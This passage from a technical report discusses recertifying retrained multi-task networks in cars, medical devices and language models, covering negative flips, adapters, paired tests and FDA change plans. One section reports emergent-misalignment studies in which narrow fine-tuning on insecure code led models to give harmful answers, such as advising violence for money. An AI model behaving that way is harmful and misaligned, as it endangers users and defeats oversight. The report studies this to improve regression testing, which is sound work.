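*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes building redundancy into the network itself. Each type of sensor, such as a camera or a laser scanner (lidar), gets its own encoder. The encoders feed a shared representation, and separate decoders use it to produce the outputs for each task. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder can still supply information.

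ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, lets developers split a demanding safety requirement between redundant subsystems if the subsystems are independent. A related condition, freedom from interference, requires that a fault in one element not make another violate its own safety requirement. Kirchner and colleagues argue that separate encoders parallel the standard's requirement for freedom from common-cause failures.

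The paper presents a concept without experiments, and it leaves for future work how to verify that the encoders' representations are independent and how to test the system under real failures. The implementation it sketches also seems to keep the sensors less separate than the general design does, because it projects the lidar points onto the camera's image plane, aligns them with the camera picture, and passes the combined data through one vision transformer. An error in the alignment or in that transformer could then corrupt the data from both sensors.

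The design could still help when a sensor fails outright, and a developer could test this by blocking the camera and counting the failures on each task. But all the decoders read one shared representation, so a fault in it can affect every task, just as a fault in a backbone can.

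## Keeping certificates valid when the model changes

Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses after a software release changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. Even thorough tests of the earlier software could not have ruled this out. The same problem arises whenever a developer retrains a shared network.

Suppose the driving network has a certificate for pedestrian detection, based on 2,995 cases without a miss. If the developer then retrains the backbone to improve lane detection, without changing the pedestrian head, the pedestrian certificate no longer applies, even if the network still detects pedestrians as well as before.

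### Why retraining the backbone voids the certificate

The pedestrian output is f(g(x)), where g is the backbone and f is the head. If this function missed more than one pedestrian in a thousand, it would have had at most a 5% chance of finding all 2,995 pedestrians in the test. Retraining replaces g with a new backbone g′, so the output becomes f(g′(x)), which nobody has tested. The old test results would be the same even if the new network missed every pedestrian, so they don't give an upper bound on its miss rate.

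Retraining can change which people the car responds to even if it moves the parameters only slightly. The car acts on boxes that score above a threshold, and if that threshold is 0.5, a tiny parameter change can move a score from 0.501 to 0.499. The size of the parameter change doesn't show how many people have scores that close to the threshold.

A proof can also lapse when the model changes. In the toy runway network, the distance output stays below 1.5 for every input in the chosen region. If retraining changes the first backbone unit from max(0, x₁ + x₂) to max(0, 1.6x₁ + x₂), the distance output becomes 2.6x₁, which reaches 1.56, above the proven limit. Renewing a proof takes computing time but no new labelled cases, so it may cost less than renewing a test.

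The old certificate can still help indirectly. The new network can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where their answers differ, so

R(new) ≤ R(old) + P(answers differ)

If each term on the right is at most 0.05% with 97.5% confidence, the new network's risk is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. Establishing each limit takes 7,376 cases, with no errors for the first term and no differences between the two networks' answers for the second. A new test takes only 2,995 cases, but the comparison needs no labels. It could therefore be less work when the requirement covers errors on all scans and three radiologists have to label each scan, provided that retraining changed very few answers.

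### Errors that move to other cases

An unchanged accuracy figure doesn't show that the network makes the same errors as before. Take a network that finds 99% of pedestrians both before and after an update:

| Pedestrians | Cases | Missed before | Missed after | Missed only after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the pavement | 9,000 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Crossing the road | 1,000 | 10 | 80 | 72 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 82 |

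The miss rate for people crossing the road has risen from 1% to 8%. The 82 people in the last column are negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips, which is 0.82% here. Other studies divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives a much higher rate if the old model was weak. If the old model got half of 10,000 cases right and the new one gets 500 of those wrong, the rate is 5% by the first definition and 10% by the second.

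With the first definition, the new miss rate equals the old one plus the negative flip rate, minus the positive flip rate (the rate of errors that the update corrected). The overall miss rate can therefore fall even when the new network misses many people whom the old one found.

Negative flips are common in language model updates. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points in the five main updates. But on one set of programming problems, where the old versions had solved 43 to 125 problems, the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those. The models always chose the most probable next word fragment, so random variation between answers doesn't explain the flips.

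The regression rate after a model update can also depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini gave a regression rate of 28.0% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A certificate for a language model therefore has to specify both the prompt and the model version.

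Retesting only the hardest cases would miss many flips. Sheng and Lu checked whether the old model had been less confident on the cases that later flipped. On one set of multiple-choice questions, it was less confident on a random flipped case than on a random unflipped one 74% to 84% of the time. On the programming problems, the figure was 44% to 64%, and chance would give 50%.

According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), flips in classification are most likely when developers add new categories, and even confident answers can flip. Extending a network from eleven findings to fifteen, for example, carries this risk.

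### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Updating a language model for one task can change seemingly unrelated behaviour. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to harmful answers on other subjects. In the original experiment, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice to use violence to make quick money.

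Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, repeated such experiments with eight open models and thirteen sets of training examples. They excluded test questions from the same field as the training examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each kind, they divided the increase in its rate by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5.

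The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its shift may reflect lost competence. The fine-tuning did not change many of the components in Qwen3.8-27B that combine information across a text, which may explain why its shift was so small.

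For twelve of the thirteen sets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers, and the shift in these models was close to zero. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on correct dosing answers therefore has little reason to expect this effect. The danger is greater if errors or malicious examples get into the training data.

The experiments also show that a small regression test can miss a change. Researchers often measure emergent misalignment with eight general questions. The eight models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on these questions on average, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Domingues and colleagues trained only one model for each combination and relied mainly on language models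 to judge the answers, so some individual figures may be unreliable.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage* but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. An apparently rapid recovery after training on good examples largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that emergent misalignment was stronger on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and harmfulness. They found no general direction of misalignment that carried over between fine-tuned models. By contrast, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated domains share a small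 set of directions. Removing these from the model's internal activity during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

Based on Li and colleagues' result, testers can start with the tasks closest to the new training data. But a correlation of −0.73 allows for exceptions, so measuring a critical task's distance from that data can't replace testing the task.

### Designs that leave a task's computation unchanged

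A certificate carries over in full if every computation that leads to the task's output stays the same. The inputs must also still come from the distribution that the certificate covers. Four designs can meet the first condition, at different costs:

| Design | When the old task's certificate carries over | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, new head | Nothing in the old task's path changes | The new task has to use existing features |
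| Separate adapters | The old task runs without the new adapter | Extra passes through the backbone |
| Expert sub-networks | The old task's routing, experts and shared layers stay fixed | More parameters, and a router to test |
| Separate models | The old model stays fixed | More memory and computing |

Freezing a backbone means leaving its parameters unchanged while training a new head, but the inputs to the old heads can still change. Many vision networks rescale a unit's value u to (u − m)/s, where m and s are its mean and standard deviation over training images. Training software may keep updating m and s even when the learned parameters are frozen. If s is 0.1 and m drifts from 0.2 to 0.3, the rescaled value falls by 1 on every image.

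The developer also has to keep the same image processing, score threshold and number format. Converting the network to less precise numbers to make it faster changes the function it computes, even without retraining. A checksum can confirm that the parameter and program files are identical. Running both versions on the same recorded images can then reveal differences caused by the computer itself.

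Freezing the backbone saves a lot of testing. If a network has eleven findings and each needs 2,995 cases without a miss, retraining the backbone means collecting 32,945 such cases, counting a case once for each finding it tests. Adding a twelfth head to a frozen backbone means collecting only the 2,995 for the new finding. But the new head can't use features that the backbone doesn't extract, so it may perform worse than it would if the backbone were retrained.

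An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that modifies a frozen network. In the common LoRA method, which Domingues and colleagues used, the developer leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 32, B and A together contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many as W. Adapters of this kind still produced the broad shifts above, because an active adapter can affect every answer. The old certificate stays valid only if the old task runs with the adapter switched off, so it is no longer valid if the developer merges the adapter into W for all tasks.

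A language model that handles one request at a time can easily switch adapters, but a car has to find lanes and pedestrians in the same image. With a separate adapter for each task, it would have to run the adapted part of the backbone once per task. Compared with using separate models, this would save memory but little computation.

In a model with expert sub-networks, a router decides which experts process each input. Freezing the old experts does not keep a certificate valid if the router changes. Suppose the router gives two experts scores of 2 and 1, which softmax converts into shares of 73% and 27%. Adding a third expert with a score of 1 changes the shares to 58%, 21% and 21%, so the output changes even though both old experts are frozen. Routing by a fixed task label avoids this. If the system guesses the task from the input instead, any misrouted cases add to the task's risk.

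Giving each task its own model separates the tasks most clearly, although the models may still share a camera, a processor and the software that acts on their outputs. For example, a pedestrian-detection network can keep its certificate even when a new planner makes the car less safe by handling the network's outputs differently.

Other methods try to retrain the whole network with few flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that relaxes a strict limit on the negative flip rate into a training term that rewards agreement with the old model, so the finished model can exceed the limit. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) instead combines the parameters of the old and new models. Both approaches may reduce flips, but each produces a new function that needs its own test.

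A developer can also keep the old model and send it the riskiest cases. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of the cases. In one update, comparing the two versions caught 29.4% of the negative flips on programming problems and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In other updates, the gain largely disappeared because the old model also failed on some cases that the new one would have got right. They chose the warning signals after seeing the results, so a deployed system might do worse.

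### "Fine-tuned from a locked foundation model"

Aidoc's description of its triage software doesn't make clear which certificates an update would affect. According to the March 2026 summary published by FDA, the four-finding product and the earlier aortic dissection product both have modules fine-tuned from a locked foundation model.

"Locked" could mean that Aidoc starts each product from the same version of the foundation model and then changes a copy. It could also mean that the foundation model's parameters stay frozen in every product and Aidoc trains only the parts added to it. In both cases, Aidoc could build the four-finding module without altering the eleven-finding one.

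The wording is unclear about whether retraining the module to find more renal stones could change its results on spleen injuries. It could if the eleven findings share parameters that Aidoc fine-tuned, but not if each finding has its own parameters on top of a frozen model. In either case, every finding would need a new test if Aidoc moved its products to a new foundation model.

A regulator could resolve this by asking for a list of the parameters each finding depends on and a list of the parameters each kind of update may change.

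### Freedom from interference in road vehicles

ISO 26262 deals with a similar problem in ordinary software. It assigns safety requirements to levels, and higher levels require more rigorous analysis, design and testing. Functions at different levels often run on one computer, and if the developer can't show freedom from interference between them, the less critical function has to meet the stricter level too.

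Engineers usually use partitioning to keep programs on a shared processor from interfering with each other. The operating system gives each program its own area of memory and its own share of processor time, so a fault in the music player can't overwrite the braking software's data or delay the brakes by keeping the processor busy. Programs that exchange data also use checks, such as checksums, to detect lost or damaged messages.

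These measures can separate two heads from each other, but not from the backbone, because both heads need its output. A checksum can show that the representation arrived intact, but not that it contains the information needed to detect a person.

Partitioning also can't prevent interference between tasks during training, because it takes effect only once the car loads the trained parameters. If training on lanes has made the backbone worse at representing pedestrians, memory protection only preserves the damaged parameters. A developer who can't separate the tasks should hold the whole backbone to the strictest requirement of any task that uses it, and treat every change to the backbone as a change to all of those tasks.

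A network that misses a pedestrian after retraining may have no fault in the sense of ISO 26262, since the computer runs the program as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards. Abrecht and colleagues explain that it applies to the intended functions of an otherwise fault-free system and requires developers to keep monitoring vehicles in use. In their list of safety concerns, which they say has inspired work on the AI safety standard ISO/PAS 8800, they assume that the system undergoes no major changes. A new sensor, for example, would require a new analysis.

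### Testing again after an update

Running the old and new networks on the same cases shows directly which errors are new. In this paired test, the cases that both networks get right or both get wrong contribute nothing to the difference between them. The evidence comes from the negative flips (b) and the positive flips (c), and the estimated rise in risk over n cases is

(b − c) / n

If the update made no difference on average, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test uses this to calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

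Testing both networks on the same pedestrians can reduce the number of cases needed. With separate samples, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between miss rates of 0.2% and 0.5% requires roughly 6,000 pedestrians per network. With shared samples, it requires about 2,600 if every flip is negative (only the new network misses the pedestrian), and about 3,500 if 0.35% of cases are negative flips and 0.05% are positive (only the old network misses). If the two networks' misses are unrelated, it requires about 6,100, although both networks can still be tested on the same images.

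On a small test set, even a large deterioration can look like chance. Suppose a scan reader misses 4 of 140 renal stones before an update, and the same 4 plus 4 others afterwards. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would be for the worse one time in 16, so the doubling in misses is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A 95% upper limit on the negative flip rate, the share of stones newly missed, would be about 6.4%.

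Like the comparison with a single-task baseline, a paired test between model versions can't replace the test against the safety limit. If the developer accepts a miss rate up to 0.1 percentage points higher at each update, ten updates can add a full percentage point. Comparing each version with the original as well as the previous one reveals this gradual decline.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed regression suite that combines important cases with earlier failures. The developer reruns it when the model, prompt template or document search changes, and after major document updates. This is a good way to stop old faults from returning, but a limit on the task risk still requires a separate random test set.

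Reusing the random set is valid if neither its cases nor its earlier results influenced the new network. This is hard to guarantee over many updates, because a developer whose network fails knows to try something else. An independent tester can limit this influence by holding the images and reporting only pass or fail. Depending on the earlier results, the developer could then have submitted any of at most 2ᵏ − 1 networks over k updates. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by that number keeps the total chance of error across all of them at or below 5%.

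The table shows how many cases this takes for a limit of 0.1%, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly approving any update:

| Updates | Fresh cases for every update, in total | One reused set, with only pass or fail reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 12 | 65,736 | about 11,300 |
| 52 | 361,088 | about 39,000 |

Reusing the test set saves labelling, but each network must complete it without a miss, and even a good network may fail. A test that allows a few misses would need more cases. The images also become outdated as streets, vehicles and cameras change. Releasing fewer, larger updates may be the simplest way to reduce the work of recertification.

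### Predetermined change control plans

Under US law, a medical device change that would normally require another application doesn't need one if it follows a plan FDA has already authorised. The details below come from FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version (2025) keeps the same three-part structure. The recommendations aren't binding.

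The first part of a plan describes the intended changes. The second sets out how the company will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release each change, with pass marks fixed beforehand. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

The testing part covers effects on other tasks. A company should show that the changed device meets the specifications it set out to improve and still meets any others the change may affect. It should compare the new version with both the original device and the last modified one, to guard against gradual decline. If a change fails for a reason the company can't resolve, it should record the failure and not release the change.

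The risk assessment also covers other functions of the device. FDA wants companies to consider each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and all the changes together. If a triage model detects fifteen findings using one shared backbone, a plan to retrain that backbone to detect renal stones better should therefore include tests of all fifteen. At Aidoc's rate of 280 scans per finding, that means 4,200 scans, counting a scan once for each finding it is used to test. If only the renal stone head changes, 280 may be enough.

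The value of a plan depends on who decides which specifications a change "may affect" and on how large the tests are. FDA reviews both when it authorises the plan, but the general guidance sets no common sample size. Under the guidance, a company may also repeat a failed performance test if the cause turns out to be unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable after a broken scanner or a labelling mistake. But if a company could always find such a cause, a device exactly at its limit would have a 9.75% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests, compared with 5% for a single test.

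Most makers of AI-enabled devices don't use predetermined change control plans, according to a research letter covering 2023 to 2025 that RAPS describes in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. FDA intends to apply the approach more widely, and its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general as a priority.
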